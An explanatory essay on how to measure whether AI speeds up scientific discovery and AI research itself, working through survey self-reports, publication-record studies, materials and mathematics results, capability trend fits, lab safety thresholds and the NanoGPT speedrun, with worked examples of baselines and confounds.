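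If a scientist works 40 hours a week with or without AI, saving seven hours means the week now holds 47 hours' worth of work, a speedup of about 1.18x. This is an uplift on new tasks, so it probably overstates the gain in value. It is also a self-report, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that researchers lose some of the time they save to checking the AI's work. The seven hours are a net saving only if the respondents subtracted the time they spent checking.

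The backlog figures are consistent with the queue described above, but they are weaker evidence of a bottleneck than they look. If a laboratory's new ideas rise from ten to 20 a month and its tests rise from ten to 15, its backlog grows even though it produces 50% more results. The survey also has no baseline from before AI. Scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, and many might have reported a growing backlog in 2019 too. A better question would be how many hypotheses they tested last year and how many in 2022.

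Records of scientists' AI use give some support to the idea that later steps set the pace. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. By Amdahl's law, faster reading and writing can't shorten a project much if experiments take up most of the time. Drug development is an extreme case, since clinical trials and the gaps between them still take about ten years.

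Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered Liao and colleagues' survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. They may be right, but they had all signed up for an AI plan, and finishing tasks faster leads to more discoveries only if those tasks were limiting the rate of discovery.

### Difference-in-differences

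Several teams have used publication records instead of scientists' own estimates, comparing authors who use AI with authors who don't. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the AI users:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the AI users' output before and after they adopt AI, and N₁ and N₂ are the comparison group's output over the same periods. Suppose the users go from four papers a year to six and the comparison group goes from two to three. The estimated effect is one extra paper a year. But both groups' output rose by 50%, so an analyst who compares percentages will find no effect.

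A permanent difference between the groups cancels out, so it doesn't matter that the users published more to begin with. But the method assumes that, without AI, the two groups' output would have changed in parallel. That assumption fails if people adopt AI when their output is about to rise anyway. A scientist who has just won a grant and hired two students will publish more next year, and also has the money and a reason to try new tools. Analysts can check whether the groups moved in parallel before adoption, but that check won't detect a grant that arrives in the same month the scientist starts using AI.

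### Preprints with signs of AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues applied this method to 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). To identify AI users, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and noted how its word choices differed from those in the originals. They then flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewritten ones. Authors counted as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract and were compared with similar authors who had none.

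After researchers adopted AI, their output rose by 36.2% relative to the comparison group on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science). Gains were larger for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (43% to 89%) than for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries (24% to 46%), as one would expect if AI mostly saves time on writing in a second language.

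As a rough measure of quality, Kusumegi and colleagues checked which preprints had appeared in a journal or at a conference by June 2024. Papers written in more complex language were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This shows that polished prose had stopped being a sign of good research, which makes it harder for editors to sort a growing number of submissions. It doesn't show that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

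Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a serious flaw in how the study dated adoption. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the probability that an author who posts n papers in a month gets at least one flag is 1 − (1 − p)^n. First flags therefore tend to come in months when an author posts many papers. The study used the month before the first flag as its baseline. That month has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be one in which the author posted few papers.

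Suppose a detector flags 20% of papers at random, and an author posts two papers a month on average, with ordinary random variation and no change over time. The month before the first flag will average 1.6 papers, and the months after it will average two. The author appears to have become 25% more productive, although the flag had nothing to do with AI.

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv part of the study and ran three placebo tests. In the first, they flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". In the second, they flagged papers at random. In the third, they ran the AI detector on papers from a period before ChatGPT existed.

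| What triggered "adoption" | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| The AI detector, as in the original study | 43% |
| An ordinary word in the abstract | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The AI detector, before ChatGPT | 12% |

Renault and colleagues argue that a rise of this kind is not evidence that LLMs had an effect, though they don't claim that LLMs had none. In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the bias was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. They compared the detector with a random flag that fired equally often, and the gain measured with the detector was still larger by about 13%, or 20% with a stricter threshold.

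Kusumegi and colleagues also tried designs that this bias can't affect. Authors with flagged papers in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in early 2024 than in early 2022, but this increase includes any general growth because there was no comparison group without AI. When the comparison group included authors who would adopt AI later, the gain was about 7%. They consider this a lower bound, because some of those later adopters began benefiting from AI during the comparison. They found no gain when they ran the same tests on data from before ChatGPT.

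Given the reply, AI users on arXiv probably did increase their output, but by roughly 7% to 25% rather than 36%. The bioRxiv and SSRN estimates used the same dating rule, so they are probably too high as well. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the increase, and none of their designs accounts for other possible causes, such as a scientist having just won a grant.

### Three times as many papers

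Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a much larger ratio in *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, and Nature published a revised version in 2026. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers in six natural sciences used AI. The Nature version covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, so "AI" includes decades of machine learning as well as chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier.

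These ratios compare two groups of people rather than the same people before and after adoption, so permanent differences between the groups affect the results. Researchers at rich, well-staffed laboratories are more likely both to publish a lot and to use AI.

Hao and colleagues also class a scientist as an AI user after a single AI paper, which favours prolific authors in the same way as the first-flag rule. In the 2024 version, 1.57% of papers used AI. If papers had been labelled as using AI at random at that rate, a scientist with five papers would have had an 8% chance of being classed as an AI user, and one with 50 papers a 55% chance.

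The 2024 version of the study put the gain in papers at 67%, or 1.67x, and the lead in reaching team leadership at four years. It used a set of 67.9 million papers. The Nature version used a different set and put the ratio at 3.02x. A university can't use an estimate that changed this much between versions to predict how many more papers its staff would write with AI, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

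To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared equal-sized samples of AI and other papers. The AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, and some of them overlapped closely. They think AI draws scientists towards established problems with plenty of data.

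A narrowing of 4.63% is small compared with a threefold gain in output. If AI did triple the number of papers, science as a whole could still cover more ground. But more of those papers would repeat one another, so the number of papers would grow faster than knowledge.

### 800 years of crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, its AI system for predicting crystal structures, had found 2.2 million new crystals, which it called equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The company also said that computer searches had found 28,000 stable materials over the previous decade. The 800-year figure probably comes from that rate, since finding 2.2 million at 2,800 a year would take 786 years.

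If so, the comparison mixes two units. The 28,000 were materials that calculations had found stable, meaning they shouldn't decompose into other compounds. Google DeepMind classed only 380,000 of its 2.2 million crystals as stable in that sense. Counting only stable materials on both sides reduces the 800 years to about 136.

The 28,000 were mostly predictions too, so they are a baseline for computer searches rather than for everything chemists know. An output equal to 136 years of predictions is still remarkable. Google DeepMind said that other laboratories had independently made 736 of its crystals, or about one in 500 of the stable ones.

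Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 380,000 and published their reply in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "material", which chemists normally reserve for a substance with some demonstrated function. Their sample can't rule out valuable compounds in the full list, but someone would still have to find, make and test them.

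That work is slow even when robots do it. A paper published alongside GNoME reported that an automated laboratory in Berkeley made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need over 400 years to make 380,000 compounds. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the 41 was a new material.

### The withdrawn MIT paper

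*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a November 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, seemed for a few months to show what happens at a real company after AI proposes a material. It described an American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more new product prototypes.

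The study seemed to have what the comparisons of publication records lacked: random assignment of who got the AI first, and outcomes that extended from the first discovery to a working product. Well-known economists praised it, and Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to it in the month it came out.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy. The paper reported smaller gains at later steps, as we would expect from the queue example, and that probably made it easier to believe. Its numbers should not be used as evidence for that pattern or for anything else.

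### A hundred open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory experiments. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. Mathematicians also name many problems decades before anyone solves them, which gives anyone measuring progress a long baseline.

Paper counts are as unreliable here as elsewhere. *Q* (August 2026), a survey of discovery rates, reports that new combinatorics papers on arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025. The increase could reflect twice as much substantive work or just more minor results.

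Counting solved problems is better, but it requires a suitable list and reliable dates. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some of the solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. Counting every change of status as a new solution would overstate how many problems were solved in that period, and so understate any later speedup.

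The list must also include problems that people solved in the past. *TCS500 benchmark* (Koucký and Rozhoň) lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026 and records when solutions appeared. This works well for tracking progress from that date on, but it can't provide a historical rate, because none of the listed problems had been solved before then.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted resolutions from 1992 onwards. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole of 1992–2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The best known of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using the company's internal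 Claude models.

There are several ways in which such a count could exaggerate the acceleration:

- **Mentions after the solution.** A newly solved problem attracts a burst of papers. If those papers count towards the ranking, they push recently solved problems into the top 100.
- **Mentions that stopped early.** A problem solved in 1995 has had 30 fewer years in which papers could mention it as open, and there were fewer papers then. It may miss the top 100 even if it was just as famous in its day, which makes the historical rate too low.
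- **Related problems.** One proof can settle several problems on the list, so 32 resolutions may come from fewer separate advances.
- **The choice of window.** Six months that end just after a wave of results are likely to be the busiest six months.

The missing past solutions are probably the biggest concern, because they affect every earlier year. The table shows how much the ratio changes with different baselines. Its last column assumes that the 32 were the only problems on the list resolved in all of 2026.

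| Baseline | Resolved per year | Ratio at the six-month pace (64 a year) | Ratio with 32 for the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 1992–2025 | at most 0.9 | at least 70 | at least 35 |
| Best earlier year | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Best earlier year, if the list misses three-quarters of past solutions | 16 | 4 | 2 |

The list would have to have missed seven of every eight problems solved in the previous record year for that year to match the 32 resolved in 2026. Even if the 32 resolutions came from only 16 separate advances, and the four in the previous record year were all separate, 2026 would still have four times as many advances as any earlier year. An existing trend cannot explain the jump either, since mathematicians had resolved at most four problems in any of the previous 34 years. The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the baseline, but it is large with every reasonable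 one.

Lists that mathematicians drew up in advance avoid the problems with mentions. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, in circulation since 2018, had 13 dated solutions between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In August, *Q* found only three problems on Green's list and four others that AI had helped to solve in 2026, wholly or in part, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. Much of the evidence came later, especially on 6 October, when OpenAI released 372 results.

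### What 372 results contain

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372 results that OpenAI released. Of these, 63% (about 234) solved a problem completely, and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6%. Three proofs were withdrawn within days, too few to change the total much.

The release also included results on 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by comparing pairs of problems and judging which was more important. This method doesn't depend on how many papers mention a problem, so it is a useful check on djbinder's list. However, language models may overrate the kinds of problem they are good at, which would give the ranking a bias of its own.

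Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 21%. These figures don't support the objection that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can take more searching than insight.

A more serious limitation is that famous problems attract unusual effort. AI companies have good reason to spend heavily on problems that will make the news, so progress on the 100 best-known problems may have sped up more than progress in mathematics as a whole. This pace also can't last, because another year with 64 resolutions would use up nearly all the remaining problems.

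Easy checking alone doesn't explain the acceleration in mathematics either. The strength of a chess program is also easy to measure, and Stockfish, the leading open-source one, has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. By August, *Q* had found no sign of acceleration in chess programs or in software for scheduling and planning problems. Its possible explanations include how much people spend on AI in each field and how well the models suit the work.

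The later steps in mathematics are understanding a proof and using it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but had no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians absorbed the ideas in all 372 papers. Unless AI takes over that work too, people with the time and expertise will have to read the papers first.

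## Testing whether AI development itself has sped up

Every leading AI company now uses AI in its own research, so none of them can be compared with a similar company that doesn't. AI development was already fast before AI could help with it, and companies put more computing power and more people into it every year. The baseline therefore has to be a past rate of progress, and anyone claiming acceleration has to show that this rate went up. A model that beats last year's isn't evidence of that, because last year's model also beat its predecessor.

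### A scale that lasts for years

To compare rates of AI progress, researchers need a scale that covers both weak and strong models. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) rarely works for long, because once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks on one scale.

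Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Researchers can place all the models on the same scale because some models took both an old, easy test and a new, hard one.

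Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better. A test for acceleration also assumes that a ten-point gain is the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. If that is wrong, steady progress can look like acceleration.

Whether a trend counts as acceleration can depend on the scale used. One example is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it curves steeply upwards on a chart in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Analysts normally use the logarithmic scale, so they count progress as accelerating only if the doubling time gets shorter.

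### One line, two lines or a curve

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the time since the first model in the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Two lines by model type | Separate a and b for reasoning models | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Line with a possible break | The slope may change once, at the best-fitting date | A new slope from that date |
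| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Yearly gains that grow by a fixed amount |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Yearly gains that grow by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

Reasoning models work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Companies began releasing them in late 2024.

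A curve with more adjustable terms usually fits past data better, even if the extra terms only capture noise. A quadratic can never fit worse than a straight line, because setting c to zero turns it into a straight line. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted models that weren't used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, and measured the errors. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated the process. The main comparison used errors over the following six months.

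Suppose the best models score 100, 110, 120 and 140 in four successive years. A straight line fitted to all four scores predicts 150 for the fifth year, a quadratic predicts 162.5, and two lines that meet in the third year predict 160. If the actual score is 160, the single line misses by 10 points and the quadratic by 2.5. This is good evidence against steady progress, but it does little to show whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

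In the real data, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index). Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

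A single line predicted best on the fourth measure, an index built from a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that companies may not have trained them for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a break in the trend.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company splits a ten-point gain across five releases, it sets more records but ends the year with the same score. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in a score for every day between releases, and its broad conclusions held in all of them.

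The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. That makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, such as choosing which experiment to run.

### A break that came before the coding agents

The timing of the break makes it poor evidence that AI sped up AI research. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025. Epoch AI links the break to several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, and people made most of those changes.

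If AI has since begun to speed up research, the trend line for reasoning models should bend upwards. Epoch AI found that a straight line fit the data for these models well up to April 2026, but some curves fit nearly as well, so a recent bend could have gone undetected.

Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. That change raises annual growth in task length from 3.3-fold to eightfold. Measured in doublings per year, the rate of progress has risen by a factor of 7/4, or 1.75. For the rate to double, the doubling time would have to fall to three and a half months.

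Anthropic illustrates the trend with three of its own models, but they give different doubling times depending on where the comparison starts.

| Period | Growth in task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to early 2025 | 4 minutes to 1.5 hours | 2.7 months |
| Early 2025 to early 2026 | 1.5 hours to 12 hours | 4 months |
| Both years | 4 minutes to 12 hours | 3.2 months |

On these figures, progress slowed in the second year, probably because the first year includes Anthropic's switch to reasoning models, which came with the one-off jump that Epoch AI found. Starting the series a year later than March 2024 would exclude that jump from the trend.

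The latest models are also hard to place on the scale. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without new tasks. If the tasks are too short to show how good a model is, a chart can flatten even while progress speeds up.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind on its own progress. The main findings in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) include that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI had automated some parts of the work but people remained involved.

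The company's index, which combines 123 models and 92 benchmarks, had risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google DeepMind credited the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

One model above a line can't show whether the slope has changed. Suppose models typically land within 0.3 points of the line, and the true rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 points a month. A model released three months later will be 0.3 points above the old line, which is within the usual scatter. After a year, the gap will be 1.2 points and much harder to attribute to scatter. The finding of no significant acceleration is therefore compatible with an acceleration that began in the summer of 2026.

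How large Argon's improvement looks depends on which earlier model it is compared with and which index is used. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 points on a separate index. That is 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's last model outside its smaller Flash class, but only 12 above Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also matches the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Google's large step may have been mostly catching up. A chart of record scores across the industry, like one of those Epoch AI used, would leave Argon out because it did not beat the existing record.

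Work practices at Google changed much faster than the index. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Any benefit to research would show up in the index only after a company had finished and tested a new model.

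The same article quotes a 29 November interview in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This can be true even if progress hasn't sped up. Suppose progress had been running at 12 points a year and would have slowed to 9 as the easy ideas ran out, but AI added 3. Progress would continue at 12 points a year, which is 1.33 times the rate without AI.

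The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what caused recent gains. The safety report attributes Argon's position above the trend line to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu attributes much of the recent progress to self-improvement. He may have had later models in mind, since Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But more frequent launches don't by themselves mean that capabilities are rising faster. The safety report is better evidence on acceleration because it compares progress with a stated trend, while Kavukcuoglu's remark has no baseline.

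### Thresholds tied to past rates

Of the three companies whose safety rules set thresholds for the speed of AI research, two have changed the baseline.

| Company | Earlier baseline | Later baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Average rate from 2018 to 2024 | Expected rate without much AI help, and the fastest rate seen without it |
| Google DeepMind | Rates from 2020 to 2024, with 2x as an example | "Historical rates", with no years or number |
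| OpenAI | Progress in 2024 | Unchanged |

Anthropic's 2025 policy set the threshold at two years' worth of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year, measured in effective compute. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly a thousandfold. Anyone with the right data could check growth against that number. But effective compute includes the computing power that companies buy, so a spending boom could have pushed growth towards the threshold without help from AI. The current wording is more relevant, but applying it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

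Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the company's framework to May 2024, with revisions in February and September 2025. The February version used a 2020–2024 baseline, which the September version replaced with "historical rates". Without fixed years, a historical rate calculated in 2028 could include two or three years of heavy AI use, so a gradual acceleration might never look substantial.

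A baseline of fixed years can instead credit AI with a speedup that had another cause. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of Epoch AI's measures, so someone applying a 2x rule to those charts could have concluded that the threshold was met before AI was doing much research. A rule about AI's contribution therefore needs both a measured rise in the rate of progress and evidence of what caused it.

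OpenAI's example of a model generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of one-fifth of the original time, which implies that the step took about 20 weeks. That is close to the 19 weeks between the full releases of the two models, in December 2024 and April 2025. But only 14 weeks passed between the preview of o1 in September 2024 and the announcement of o3 that December, and one-fifth of that is less than three weeks.

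OpenAI's lower threshold also uses 2024 as its baseline, but it is based on how much a model helps researchers rather than on the pace of progress. A model reaches it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

### Which model bent the line

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had fallen well short of doubling the pace of progress. That judgement rested largely on how Anthropic converted researchers' output into overall progress, a conversion Greenblatt disputed. Anthropic also argued that even if AI had changed the slope of its capability trend, the cause would be the earlier models that helped build Mythos Preview, not Mythos Preview itself.

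The argument is right about the order of events. If model A helps researchers build model B, A's help shows up in B's score. B's own help will show up only in the score of the next model, C.

But Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion. If weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, we should expect a stronger model to cause an even larger one. A steeper slope at Mythos Preview would therefore be a reason to worry more about the model's effects. Greenblatt called this a minor or moderate problem with the assessment, and it matters only if AI did cause a change in slope.

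This delay is a general weakness of using trend tests as safety checks. A company that waits for the trend line to bend will learn how B affects research only after it has built C. To judge B in time, the company has to measure how much B helps its researchers now and estimate how that will affect progress.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A fixed task with fixed hardware removes some of these problems. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants therefore can't get faster times by using more chips.

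METR studied the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. A METR researcher used Claude Code to help classify each record by the source of its main idea.

| Source of the idea | Example | Speedup | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | Flash Attention 3, a faster library for one part of the model | 6.7x | Just over half |
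| Adapted with significant changes | Shortcut connections borrowed from image models | 3.0x | Just under a third |
| Invented in the speedrun | Muon, a new method for updating a model during training | 1.6x | About a seventh |

The three speedups multiply to give roughly the total, so the shares in the last column are based on their logarithms. The classification depends on judgement because the line between an adapted idea and an invented one is not always clear.

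Most of the early gains came from catching up with published research. Of the first 20 records, up to January 2025, only Muon was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contributors could import each known technique only once, so extending the early trend would set the baseline too high. Against that baseline, AI could appear to have slowed progress even if it helped a good deal with the later, harder improvements.

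The starting point also matters. A 31x speedup in 22 months is about 6.5x a year. METR cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, which estimate that efficiency has improved by about 1.6x to 1.7x a year since the original GPT-2 in 2019. Those analyses measure the number of calculations needed for training, while the speedrun measures time, so its speedup also includes gains from using the same chips better.

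The official history lists AI agents as contributors to four of the records, each with a human co-contributor. The ideas in these records were all imported or adapted, and METR rated none of them as deep. But shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21x of the 31x speedup, and the AI records resembled recent records set by people alone. One agent also found that the training software had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing.

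Four records are too few to show whether AI changed the pace. METR doesn't know how many failed attempts came before them, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them. The agents may also have seen relevant ideas in their training data. A better test would start agents from a chosen record and compare their progress with what people achieved from the same point with similar effort.

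Anthropic runs a related test on each new model, asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Speedups multiply, so 52x is a little less than three successive 4x improvements, although each improvement is usually harder to find than the last.

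These scores show a rapid improvement in optimising code but not necessarily in inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention by asking models to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye used only one technique for comparison, so another might have given a different result.

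The sources of the speedrun's gains suggest that AI that mainly imports and adapts ideas could still speed up a lot of research, but it would need a continuing supply of ideas to import. Gains on a small task may also disappear at a larger scale. In another Anthropic experiment, two researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, while a team of AI agents closed 97% in 800 total hours, but the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The human baseline also involved much less work, since two people working for a week put in about 80 hours between them.

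### Subtracting computing power and staff

Outside a contest that keeps the chips fixed, researchers have to separate AI's contribution from the growth in everything else. One way is to estimate how fast research would have gone with only the extra computing power and staff, then divide the observed speed by that estimate.

Suppose a company's research runs 1.8 times as fast as it did two years ago. Its computing power for experiments has doubled, and its new hires have helped as much as if the original staff worked 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula for research speed gives a speedup of 1.2^0.55 × 2^0.45, or 1.51x, without AI. That leaves a speedup of 1.8/1.51, or 1.19x, to attribute to AI. The table also shows the results at both ends of Greenblatt's range of weights.

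| Weight on labour | Weight on computing power | Speed expected without AI | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.40x | 1.29x |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.51x | 1.19x |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.72x | 1.05x |

AI may have made research 29% or only 5% faster, depending on the weights. The leftover part also includes anything else that changed, such as better management or a lucky discovery. The formula ignores that research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. If research did get harder, AI contributed more than the table shows.

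An analyst who compares progress with a past trend needs to subtract only the effect of growth in computing power beyond the old rate. If a company's computing power has doubled every two years for a decade, that growth helped produce the old trend and is already in the baseline. The amounts to subtract can be large, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

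A company could get better evidence by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, while keeping each team's computing power the same. The teams that waited would be a comparison group, though they would benefit from any discoveries the first teams shared. The trial would measure only the effect of one new model on teams that already use AI. A company competing with rivals may also not want to make some researchers wait.

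Companies have started to publish more of the necessary figures. OpenAI divides its measures into inputs (such as the use of agents), process (such as research activity) and outputs. The outputs include lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the ECI, which is the only measure of how capable the resulting models are.

METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic is still the most direct attempt to separate the causes. Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't repeat the calculation with different assumptions about computing power and staff.

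## How to make and check an acceleration claim

Outsiders can check a speedup only if they know which numbers went into it. They learn very little from "AI tripled the speed of our bug fixes," even if it is true. A checkable version would include eight items, filled in here for an invented software company.

| Item | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Activity and unit | Repairs of bugs that customers report in one product, counting each bug once |
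| Start and end of the clock | From the customer's report to the release of a repair |
| Comparison | Repairs with AI in 2026, against repairs without AI in the same months, with a random draw deciding which bugs go where |
| Baseline period and reason | 2024 as well, because it was the last full year before the company bought coding agents |
| Pre-existing trend | An average of 12 days per repair in 2022 and 9 in 2024 |
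| Other changes | Six new engineers and a faster testing system in 2025 |
| Final outcome | The share of repairs that fail, so that customers report the bug again |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval for the speedup |

In 2026 the average repair took 3 days with AI and 5 days without it. The company gets "tripled" by comparing 3 days with the 9 days repairs took in 2024. If repair times had kept falling at the old rate, they would have reached 6.75 days in 2026, which gives a speedup of 2.25x. The speedup is 1.67x when compared with repairs done without AI in the same months. The new engineers and the testing system helped with both kinds of repair, so their effects cancel out in this comparison.

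The company should publish all three figures side by side, because readers need them for different purposes. A customer who wants to know how much sooner repairs arrive than in 2024 needs the 3x figure, while a manager deciding whether to keep paying for the AI needs the 1.67x figure.

Accounting for failed repairs could change the speedup again. If 40% of repairs with AI fail, compared with 10% of those without it, and engineers redo each failed repair in the same way, a lasting repair takes an average of 3/0.6 = 5 days with AI and 5/0.9 = 5.6 days without it. The speedup is then only 1.1x.

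### Fixing the baseline in advance

Anyone who chooses a baseline after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the most impressive number. Even an honest analyst who tries several baselines will sometimes find an effect that isn't there. If AI has no effect, and each of five independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing one by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one will.

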